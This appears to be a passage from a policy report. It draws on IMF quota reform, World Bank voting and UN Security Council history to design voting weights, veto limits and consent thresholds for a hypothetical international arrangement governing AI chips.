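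Lipscy therefore expected dissatisfied members to have more success at the Bank. *Explaining Institutional Change* reports that bargaining outcomes at the two institutions diverged sharply, in the direction he predicted. In the early 1980s, for example, Japan demanded more votes and more staff positions at both, and threatened to withhold money otherwise. Lipscy found that Japan achieved its aims much faster at the Bank.

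The comparison controls for a lot, but the two institutions may differ in more than one way. Vestergaard and Wade suggest another reason the Bank has been ahead of the IMF on some reforms: its development work attracts more pressure from campaigners. Kaya, in *Power and Global Economic Institutions*, examines the two separately and criticizes accounts of the 2008 to 2010 vote shifts for lumping them together.

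The Bank's later record also does not fit well with Lipscy's claim that institutions facing severe competition adapt quickly. By 2018 China had an alternative in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, yet the Bank's reform that year moved only half a percentage point of the votes from rich countries to developing ones. China gained 1.26 points, while the IMF's 2023 review moved no votes at all. Competition may well have made the Bank change faster than the IMF, but neither kept up with changes in the world economy. Vestergaard and Wade attribute much of the resistance to American rivalry with China and to Japan's determination to stay ahead of it, and a rival bank would not remove either motive.

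Carrying out a threat to leave does not always work. The United States demanded more influence for large contributors at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and withdrew after the other members refused. An American official predicted that the pressure would speed up reform, but according to Lipscy, serious reform began only in 1999, fifteen years after the threat. The remaining members had less money, but they could continue without the United States.

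D's departure from a chip arrangement would probably hurt the others more. If D made powerful chips without guarantee processors, the limits that A, B and C had accepted would slow only their own models and no longer protect them from D's. D could therefore bargain hard if it could make the chips without help. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that states might deliberately keep it that way so that none could leave and produce them alone. This would make the arrangement more stable but, if Lipscy is right, it would also help the founders keep outdated votes for longer, because D would have nowhere else to go.

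### More seats and the same vetoes

Founders find it easier to add members than to give up vetoes. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 113 by the end of 1963, many of them newly independent, but the Security Council still had eleven seats. The UN General Assembly's *Question of equitable representation on the Security Council* (1964) records that on 17 December 1963 the Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to enlarge the Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained.

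Any of those four could have stopped the enlargement afterwards, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter. All five ratified it, though they had no legal obligation to, and it took effect in August 1965. The most likely explanation is that refusing would have offended dozens of states whose support they wanted, while agreeing did them little harm.

The amendment added four elected members and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. When all five permanent members agreed, they now needed the support of four of the ten elected members, up from two of six. Blocking a decision now took seven of the ten elected members, compared with five of six before. The elected members gained some influence as a group, but each permanent member could still block any important decision alone.

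Proposals to change the permanent seats on the UN Security Council have failed. Lipscy notes that Japan has outranked France and Britain on one common index of national power since about the 1970s. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid around 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, while China and Russia together paid less than 5 per cent, although China has since become the second-largest contributor. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan sought permanent seats and offered not to use a veto for fifteen years, but the proposal never came to a vote. UN members promised again in 2024 to enlarge the Council, and the United States supported two permanent seats without vetoes for African states. In 2026 the Council still had fifteen members, and the same five held vetoes.

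A could make a similar concession by admitting several small states with too few votes to end its veto. The arrangement would look more representative, and the newcomers might together block some updates. D would gain nothing from this and would have to wait until its departure threatened A more than losing the veto did.

### When a state gains more by staying

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of that choice. Two rival states or blocs have an agreement, and each can either keep to it or secretly break it to get ahead in AI. Once one side discovers that the other has cheated, the agreement collapses and they race. Neither side gains by cheating first if

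U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race, relative to the value of keeping the agreement, U(C), which is set at 1. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the probability that the state that cheats first wins, if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and catastrophe are each worth zero. The left side is therefore the average payoff from cheating, and the right side is the payoff from staying in the agreement.

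Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The condition becomes 1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D) < 1, so a state prefers to stay as long as its chance of winning is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think good verification could keep the chance below this limit by exposing cheating early. The limit depends heavily on the value of winning, and falls to 0.56 if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement.

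If a race is dangerous enough, even a state that is certain to win does better by staying in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie put this cutoff at P(doom) > 1 ÷ U(W), but their inequality gives P(doom) > 1 − 1 ÷ U(W) when P(W|D) is 1. The two agree only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 4 and P(doom) is 0.3, the printed cutoff of 0.25 implies that the agreement is always stable. The correct cutoff is 0.75, and a state with more than a 36 per cent chance of winning would do better to cheat.

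The model does not include votes, but votes can affect the value of staying. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that is behind could raise the leader's value of staying, U(C), by offering concessions, and extra votes are one such concession. The leader then stays if its payoff from cheating is less than U(C), instead of less than 1. If more votes raised D's value of staying to 1.1, D would stay as long as its chance of winning was below 0.81.

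Suppose D believes it would have an 80 per cent chance of winning the race if it cheated. Cheating is then worth 1.35 × 0.8, or 1.08, to D, so it leaves under the old votes and stays under the new ones. A loses perhaps a tenth of the value it gets from the agreement when the votes change, which leaves it with 0.9. But if D cheats first, A has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, and its payoff falls to 0.27. A should therefore prefer to give up the votes.

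But A will yield only if it believes D. If D's real chance of winning were 70 per cent, it would stay without any concession, but it would still have good reason to claim 80. Visible investments, such as factories that could make unrestricted chips, would make the claim more convincing. They would also raise D's real chance and make the other members more suspicious. The model may therefore explain why founders yield late, after a challenger has prepared to leave.

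The model's assumptions are crude, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Most governments would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive. If losing were worth 0.2 instead of zero, the limit of 0.74 would fall to 0.70. They also think that rule-enforcing chips could be less stable than an agreement based on verification alone. A state that secretly escapes the controls gets a longer lead, because its rivals' chips remain under the rules while they look for a way out. Giving such a state more votes would do little to keep it in the arrangement.

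### Remedies agreed at the founding

The best time to deal with a future blocker is before anyone knows who it will be. The founders could make A's veto expire by signing two lists on their first day, one with the veto and one without it, and having the chips switch to the second after ten years. A would not have to sign anything at the switch. With a divided key, the founders would need to schedule a new key instead.

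An expiry date does not bind founders who can change it by themselves. At the World Bank, the five largest shareholders may each appoint a director. When China became the third-largest in 2010, Britain and France tied for fifth, and the board let both keep a director "solely as a temporary measure" until the first election after 2015. Both still had one in 2025. In the chip arrangement, A, B and C could cancel the second list with their 85 votes, so D should insist that any change to the schedule also require D's signature.

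Ending A's veto on a single date also gives A a reason to leave in the year before, while it is still strong, because staying is about to become less valuable. Losses in small steps would be safer. The World Bank's 2018 reform limited each country's loss to 5 per cent of its existing voting power. Under that limit, A would fall from 40 per cent to 38, then 36.1, and would drop below 30 at the sixth review. This would take six years with annual reviews, but thirty with the Bank's five-year interval, by which time the chips in use would have gone through several generations. The limit and the interval both have to suit the pace at which chips are replaced.

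Reserved votes can raise D's share without taking votes from anyone, which helps avoid the first dispute but does little to avoid later ones. If the founders had set some aside and gave D 22 of them, D would hold 37 of 122 votes, about 30 per cent, and A would keep both its 40 votes and its veto. A would find this much easier to accept than a transfer. But D would gain a veto over policy updates as well, and all four founders could block access-structure changes. The reserve would also have fewer votes left for new members.

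Vestergaard and Wade propose that by 2030 no country's share of World Bank votes should be more than 20 per cent above or below the share calculated by the formula. At the same time, they would remove every member's right to refuse dilution. Among the founders, A has 25 per cent of production, so the limit would allow it at most 30 per cent of the votes, one vote short of a veto. D would receive at least 24 per cent. The rule tolerates small errors in the data and lets members negotiate within the range, though A would still fight over every point near the limit.

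A founder may accept losing votes if it is compensated. Vestergaard and Wade imagine a deal in which China pays more towards the World Bank's fund for poor countries and receives more votes, while the United States pays less and keeps its veto. D could offer A money, chips or access to its data centres. But once A had given up its votes, it would have little power to make D keep its promises. The founders could divide the exchange into stages, so that each transfer of votes took effect only after D had delivered the compensation for it.

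They could also protect groups of states instead of individual founders. The World Bank's guarantee agency adds parity votes to share-based votes so that two categories of members have equal power however much capital each contributes, according to the Bretton Woods Project. Splitting votes equally between chip producers and chip users would stop either group from outvoting the other as production moved. It would not protect A from D, because both are producers.

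No remedy will satisfy every founder, but some combinations are much harder to block. If votes moved towards an agreed formula in small annual steps, and the chips were programmed in advance to accept them, A would have time to adjust but no later opportunity to refuse. A might still demand a narrow veto over rules aimed at its own chips. The others would probably do better to grant that at the founding, even in imperfect wording, than to leave A with a general veto that they would later have to make larger concessions to remove.

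## What the IMF quota stalemate shows

The founders' 85 per cent rule has a precedent at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty. Changing its members' shares takes 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block a change alone. Members last agreed to shift votes among themselves in 2010, and the change took effect in 2016. In 2023 they agreed to enlarge the fund while keeping the same shares. Three years later, the enlargement still appeared to be waiting for American consent.

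### How quotas become votes

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much it must pay in and accounts for most of its votes. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow and sets its share when the IMF hands out new special drawing rights (SDRs) as reserves. Quotas are measured in SDRs, the IMF's own unit of account, worth about $1.35 each in late 2026. A government that wants more votes therefore has to put in more money.

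A member has one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus basic votes, which are the same for everyone. Basic votes make up 5.502 per cent of the total. The 191 members share them equally, so each receives about 0.0288 per cent. A member with *q* per cent of all quotas has this percentage of the votes:

0.94498*q* + 0.0288

The United States has 17.43 per cent of quotas, which gives it 16.5 per cent of the votes. The Marshall Islands have 0.001 per cent of quotas but about 0.03 per cent of the votes, so their share of votes is roughly thirty times their share of quotas.

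Until 2011 each IMF member had 250 basic votes, however large the total became. Every quota increase added other votes, so basic votes fell from 11.3 per cent of the total in the IMF's early years to about 2 per cent, although nobody had voted to weaken small members. A founder's veto in the chip arrangement weakens in the same way when the thresholds are fixed numbers and a new state joins. The IMF solved the problem by setting basic votes at a fixed percentage of the total.

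### Which decisions need 85 per cent

Under the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, the Board of Governors can admit a country and set its first quota by a simple majority of the votes cast. Each member has one seat on the Board. The United States cannot block an applicant alone. Liechtenstein joined this way in October 2024 as the 191st member. A small newcomer barely changes anyone's share, so the large members have little to lose from an easy admission vote. A chip arrangement would have less reason to copy the rule if its next applicant might be a major producer.

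Changing an existing quota takes 85 per cent of all votes. The 190 members other than the United States have only 83.5 per cent, so the United States can block a change alone. Smaller members can also block a change by acting together. Japan, Germany and France have enough votes to do so, with about 15.5 per cent between them, but Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa fall short with about 14.2 per cent.

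Most amendments to the Articles need acceptance by three fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes. Every member must accept a change to a few provisions, including the rule that a member's quota cannot be changed without its consent. Read literally, though, the amendment clause does not include itself among the provisions that need unanimity. Members could in theory remove the unanimity requirement first and then the consent rule. The chip founders would also have to prevent this kind of double amendment.

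The consent rule protects the size of a member's quota but not its share of the total. The IMF can therefore shift voting shares by giving some members larger quota increases than others. The founders of the chip arrangement could do the same with votes. If A kept its 40 votes and the members wanted A, B, C and D to hold 25, 25, 20 and 30 per cent, the total would have to rise from 100 to 160, with B holding 40 votes, C 32 and D 48. A's share would fall from 40 per cent to 25, even though it lost no votes.

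At the IMF, such a change needs a larger total quota, and therefore more money. The United States keeps its veto as long as it has more than about 15.84 per cent of quotas. If its own quota stayed the same, the other members could raise the IMF's total by about 10 per cent before the United States lost its veto. If China received the whole increase, its quota share would rise from 6.4 per cent to 14.9, and every other member's would fall by about 9 per cent. China would then have 14.1 per cent of the votes, still too few for a veto. A large correction could therefore leave the American veto in place, but Japan and the European members would have to accept smaller shares.

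### The 2008 formula

Since 2008 the IMF has calculated what each member's quota should be from four measures, each expressed as a share of the world total:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The GDP figure is weighted 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, mainly for trade and investment income. Variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a guide to how much it might need to borrow. Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets.

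A state with 20 per cent of GDP, 10 per cent of openness, 10 per cent of variability and 30 per cent of reserves would score 10 + 3 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 16. The exponent of 0.95, called the compression factor, shrinks large scores relative to small ones, and the IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Before compression, a score of 16 is 4 times a score of 4 and 1,600 times a score of 0.01. After compression, those ratios fall to about 3.7 and 1,100. Compression therefore changes the relative shares of major economies only slightly but helps the smallest members considerably.

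The table shows the actual shares and whether the formula would raise or lower them. The quota shares for every member except the United States come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and the vote shares follow from the equation above.

| Member | Actual quota share (%) | Vote share (%) | Quota share under the 2008 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43 | 16.50 | lower |
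| Japan | 6.47 | 6.14 | lower |
| China | 6.40 | 6.08 | about double or more |
| Germany | 5.59 | 5.31 | similar |
| France | 4.23 | 4.03 | lower |

The choice of measure matters a great deal for the two largest economies. Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, a partisan Bulgarian commentary, puts the American share of world GDP at purchasing power parity at 14.83 per cent in 2025 and China's at 19.61 per cent. If quotas matched those figures, the United States would have 14 per cent of the votes and no veto, while China would have 18.6 per cent and a veto. Measuring openness favours Europe, because trade between European countries counts as foreign trade even when they share a currency.

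IMF quotas don't change automatically when the data change. The formula produces a figure that members negotiate over, and they may agree on a different one or fail to agree at all. If a chip arrangement also treated its formula as a guide, A could argue for its old votes at every review.

### Three reviews since 2010

The Articles require a general review of quotas at least every five years. The fourteenth, which the governors approved in December 2010, doubled total quotas and moved more than six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing and under-represented members. China's share rose from about 4 per cent to 6.4, while the United States kept its veto.

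These increases needed the consent of members holding 70 per cent of quotas, so the United States could not have blocked them alone. But the members made the increases depend on a separate amendment to the Articles, requiring all of the IMF's executive directors to be elected, which needed 85 per cent of the voting power. Congress did not approve the package until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. The five-year delay was slightly longer than most AI chips stay useful for frontier work.

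Some members took even longer. The IMF's *Extension of the Periods for Consent to and Payment of Quota Increases* (June 2016) proposed giving members six more months to consent to quota increases, including those from 2008. The IMF extended the period for the fourteenth review every six months until 2019 and yearly after that. Two members still had not consented in October 2025. By then they were delaying only their own increases, because enough others had consented for the reform to take effect.

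The fifteenth review ended in February 2020 without any quota increase. Members instead doubled the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), standing credit lines through which 40 participants lend to the IMF. The NAB carries no votes, so the IMF kept its lending capacity without any member losing influence.

In December 2023 the governors concluded the sixteenth review with a 50 per cent increase in every member's quota. An equal percentage increase does not change any member's share of the total, so China stays at 6.40 per cent and the United States at 17.43 per cent. Vote shares also stay the same, because the number of basic votes rises in proportion to total quotas.

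The table separates agreement on new shares from the members' later consent.

| General review | Agreement on new shares | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteenth (2010) | More than six points moved | January 2016 |
| Fifteenth (2020) | None, and no increase | Nothing to consent to |
| Sixteenth (2023) | None, but a 50% increase for everyone | Apparently still waiting in December 2026 |
| Seventeenth (due by December 2028) | Under discussion | – |

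### An increase that moves no votes

The IMF's 2023 quota increase takes effect only when members holding 85 per cent of quotas have consented. By 29 October 2025, according to the IMF, 132 members holding 72.78 per cent had consented. The United States, one of the 59 that had not, held 17.43 per cent. Its consent alone would have raised the total to 90.21 per cent. If every other member had consented without it, the total would have been 82.57 per cent, still short of the threshold.

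A similar condition applied to the NAB, whose participants are to lend less once members have paid in more. Participants providing 90 per cent of the credit had to consent, and those that had done so provided 83.90 per cent. The United States was one of the two participants that had not yet consented.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2026 that his government was working to secure congressional approval for the quota increase, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury International Programs FY 2027* asks Congress to authorise and fund the increase. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that the United States would keep its veto and that no country would gain power over another. The increase therefore seems to pose very little threat to American influence.

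A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June, would end the authority to lend about 9.2 billion SDRs through the NAB once the NAB reduction took effect, but no earlier than the quota increase. This would prevent the old commitment from ending before the new one began. Congress does not appear to have approved the increase by early December 2026.

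Meanwhile the IMF has kept extending the deadline. The 25-member Executive Board can do this by a simple majority of the votes cast and did so four times between November 2024 and May 2026. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) set the latest known deadline, 15 November 2026. Peru was still preparing its consent after that date, so the board has probably extended the deadline again. Gestión's *Autorizan aumento de la cuota del Perú en el FMI* reports that the lower house approved Peru's increase by 82 votes to 13, with 9 abstentions, and sent it to the Senate.

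A simple majority can therefore keep the offer open, but only the United States can complete it. The extensions save the other members from starting again, but they also mean that a government loses nothing by missing a deadline.

#### What a lower consent threshold would have done

The governors' 2023 resolution set the 85 per cent threshold for consents. The Articles require 85 per cent of the votes to approve a quota change, and each member's consent to its own increase. They let the governors decide how many members must consent before anyone's increase takes effect. Under the 70 per cent threshold of 2010, members would already have met the quota condition by October 2025.

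But the United States would have had a strong reason to reject that threshold. Suppose every other member's quota rose by half while the American quota stayed at 17.43. The total would be 17.43 + 1.5 × 82.57, or 141.3, and the American share would fall to 12.3 per cent. The United States would then have 11.7 per cent of the votes and lose its veto, even though the increase was meant to leave voting shares unchanged.

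In 2010 the link to the amendment protected the United States from this. A chip arrangement needs similar protection if each member's new votes take effect when its government ratifies them. If B, C and D had ratified a 50 per cent increase and A's parliament had not, A would have 40 votes, B 37.5, C 30 and D 22.5, or 130 in all. A's share would be 30.8 per cent, barely enough to veto policy updates at a 70 per cent threshold. If the increase were 60 per cent, A would lose its veto. All the new weights should therefore take effect together, and signing the whole table of weights as one file would ensure this on each chip.

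Once members holding 85 per cent of quotas have consented, the remaining governments have a reason to hurry. A member that never consented would lose about a third of its share, because its quota would stay the same while almost every other member's rose by half. The United States does not face this pressure, because no other member's increase can take effect without its consent.

### No agreement on new shares

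Congress's approval would not give China a larger share. That requires a separate agreement, which members have postponed several times. In October 2024 their deadline for developing possible approaches to realignment was still June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) reported that by April 2025 they had moved the deadline to spring 2026 and reduced the task to a set of principles.

These became the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April. Under them, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while protecting the shares of the poorest members and avoiding "excessive change" for any member in a single review. A formula should continue to guide the changes, along with other considerations members find relevant. All members should carry out agreed reforms promptly.

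The principles contain no figures, penalties or date for a new formula. A member that wants a quick correction can cite the sentence about the world economy, and one that wants to keep its share can cite the ban on excessive change. The principles do record that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still works and have agreed to develop a new one. That is some progress, but until a new formula exists, anyone can object to the figures from the old one.

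Ministers and central bankers endorsed the principles on 17 April 2026 through the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), which advises the governors, and said they would guide discussions under the seventeenth review and later ones. The IMFC has no formal votes and usually works by consensus, according to the IMF's *Statements Given on the Occasion of the International Monetary and Financial Committee* (2026). Its endorsement therefore showed that members could accept the wording, but not that 85 per cent of votes supported any particular change.

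#### What the members want

In his October 2026 statement, Bessent said any future realignment should reflect members' relative positions in the world economy and use a new formula. That alone sounds close to what China wants, but *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that he also wanted future reviews to be based on whether the IMF needs more resources, and said that it has enough. Members normally shift shares by distributing an increase unevenly, so a review that finds no need for more money may have nothing to distribute. The principles, by contrast, describe general reviews as occasions to consider both resources and shares.

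China has pressed for faster quota reform. In its October 2024 statement, quoted by the Bretton Woods Project (2024), it argued that preparations for the seventeenth review need not wait for the sixteenth to take effect. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, pressed for quota reform again in April 2026, as Jennings reports in *China presses IMF for quota reform, better surveillance of advanced economies*. According to Pogled.info, he called that October for firm deadlines and an immediate review of the formula.

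France, Germany and the United Kingdom had consented to the 50 per cent increase by October 2025. They also have an interest in how the new formula treats openness, since a formula that relied more on GDP would probably favour China at their expense. Japan has also consented, and its quota is only 0.07 points larger than China's. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) cites Japan as an example of a member that does not want to lose quota share. These countries can support a larger fund and still resist a change in quota shares.

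Developing countries want both the quota increase and the redistribution. The *2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* (2026) of the G-24, which includes low-income countries, called for timely completion of the sixteenth review and "timely and meaningful progress" on the seventeenth. Brazil asked for concrete progress on the seventeenth in October 2025. The poorest members have a narrower concern, that a formula based on economic size could shrink their already tiny shares. The IMFC (2025) promised to protect those shares in any realignment, and the Diriyah Principles repeat the promise, so the share that China gains will have to come from other members.

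The October 2026 meetings in Bangkok produced no known agreement on a new formula or new shares. Nearly half the delegates at one session walked out while Russia's finance minister spoke. The chair said that all members had nevertheless agreed to the final statement, according to The Straits Times' *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official*. The five-year limit gives members until December 2028 to conclude the seventeenth review, but it does not oblige them to change anything, as the fifteenth review showed.

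Washington may also attach new conditions to a redistribution. congress.wiki's *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill meant to prevent quota increases for large shareholders that manipulate exchange rates. The Treasury would have to report its findings seven days before a quota vote. Such a law would make China's votes depend partly on a currency dispute, much as A might link D's votes to trade.

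### What happens if nobody agrees

IMF members can tolerate a deadlock unusually easily because no member's votes expire and the organisation continues to lend. In October 2025 the IMF described itself as adequately resourced, although the quota increase approved almost two years earlier was not yet in force. Besides the NAB, it could use bilateral loans from governments and central banks. By then 36 of these lenders, providing about 86 per cent of the money, had extended their agreements until the increase took effect, although 29 of them set a limit of December 2027. Delays by six other lenders had temporarily reduced lending capacity by only about 2 per cent.

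The quota increase mostly replaces borrowed money with permanent money. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that it would make the IMF's $1 trillion lending capacity more immediately available from its own resources. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, wanted the increase because the future is uncertain, but said the organisation already had a "big cushion". Legislators can reasonably treat an increase like this as less urgent than other business. The IMF's borrowing probably weakens the pressure on members to agree on their shares, though it protects countries that need a loan while the members argue.

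Chips can have a much harsher default. If they lock when their rules expire, members must agree on some set of rules every few months. D could block renewals until it received more votes, but only if B or C also refused to sign.

The threat would disappear if a simple majority could extend the current rules, including the old weights. The arrangement would then be much closer to the IMF, with a safe default and little pressure for reform. Locking the chips would put more pressure on A, but it would also let any group that could block updates make demands unrelated to outdated votes. The founders should probably accept slower reform rather than risk shutting down every data centre, and rely on automatic reweighting to keep votes current.

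A dissatisfied member could also do more damage by itself in a chip arrangement than in the IMF. A country with large reserves can stay in the IMF without borrowing from it. Georgieva observed that Brazil and India do not need IMF loans but still need its economic monitoring and its support for their neighbours. Their self-reliance does not stop the IMF from lending to anyone else. But if D built powerful chips without guarantee processors, it would undermine the limits that every other member had accepted. The IMF's survival with outdated shares is therefore weak evidence that a chip arrangement could survive with outdated votes.

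The effect on bargaining is less certain. D's ability to leave might make A yield sooner than the United States has at the IMF. But it might also convince A that extra votes would not keep D inside for long. World Bank members have alternatives, yet reform there has still been slow, so being able to leave does not guarantee a concession.

### Which lessons apply to chips

A veto would work the same way in a chip key arrangement, because a member with a blocking share can also block any change that would remove that share. The US veto at the IMF does not depend on anything specific to money or on the number of other members, and the United States could keep it even if all 190 of them voted to take it away.

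The two delays need different remedies. A binding formula adopted at the founding may help when members cannot agree on new shares, because it leaves them less to negotiate later. But even a better formula makes no difference when members agree and a legislature is slow to approve the change. For that, the founders have to write into the treaty either advance consent to changes within set limits or a rule for what happens when a government does not respond. They would need both remedies, since the IMF's members have had trouble with agreement and consent at the same time.

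The chip arrangement could avoid much of the IMF's financial difficulty. An IMF quota increase commits public money, which gives Congress a reason to examine it even when the US veto is safe. Chip votes need not cost anything, so the founders could issue another 60 without asking any parliament for funds. A correction would not have to wait until the arrangement needed more money, and members could not oppose it by arguing that the budget was adequate. A could still veto the new votes, and parliaments might still want a say over rules that affect national security.

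The 2010 reform also shows the risk of packaging changes together. Its quota increases needed the consent of members holding 70 per cent of quotas, but they were tied to an amendment and so had to wait for the US Congress. The chip founders could keep reweighting separate from changes to the approval code or the membership, so that a dispute over one would not delay the others. This would rule out some useful bargains, since A might agree to lose votes only as part of a larger deal. The 2010 package also ensured that the United States would not lose its veto if it was slow to approve its own increase. The founders could provide the same protection more simply by having all new weights take effect at once.

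The IMF's timetable would be the worst part for the chip arrangement's founders to copy. Five years between reviews and five more for consent could add up to ten years, which is more than two generations of frontier chips. By then, D could have built enough unrestricted chips to make its votes irrelevant.
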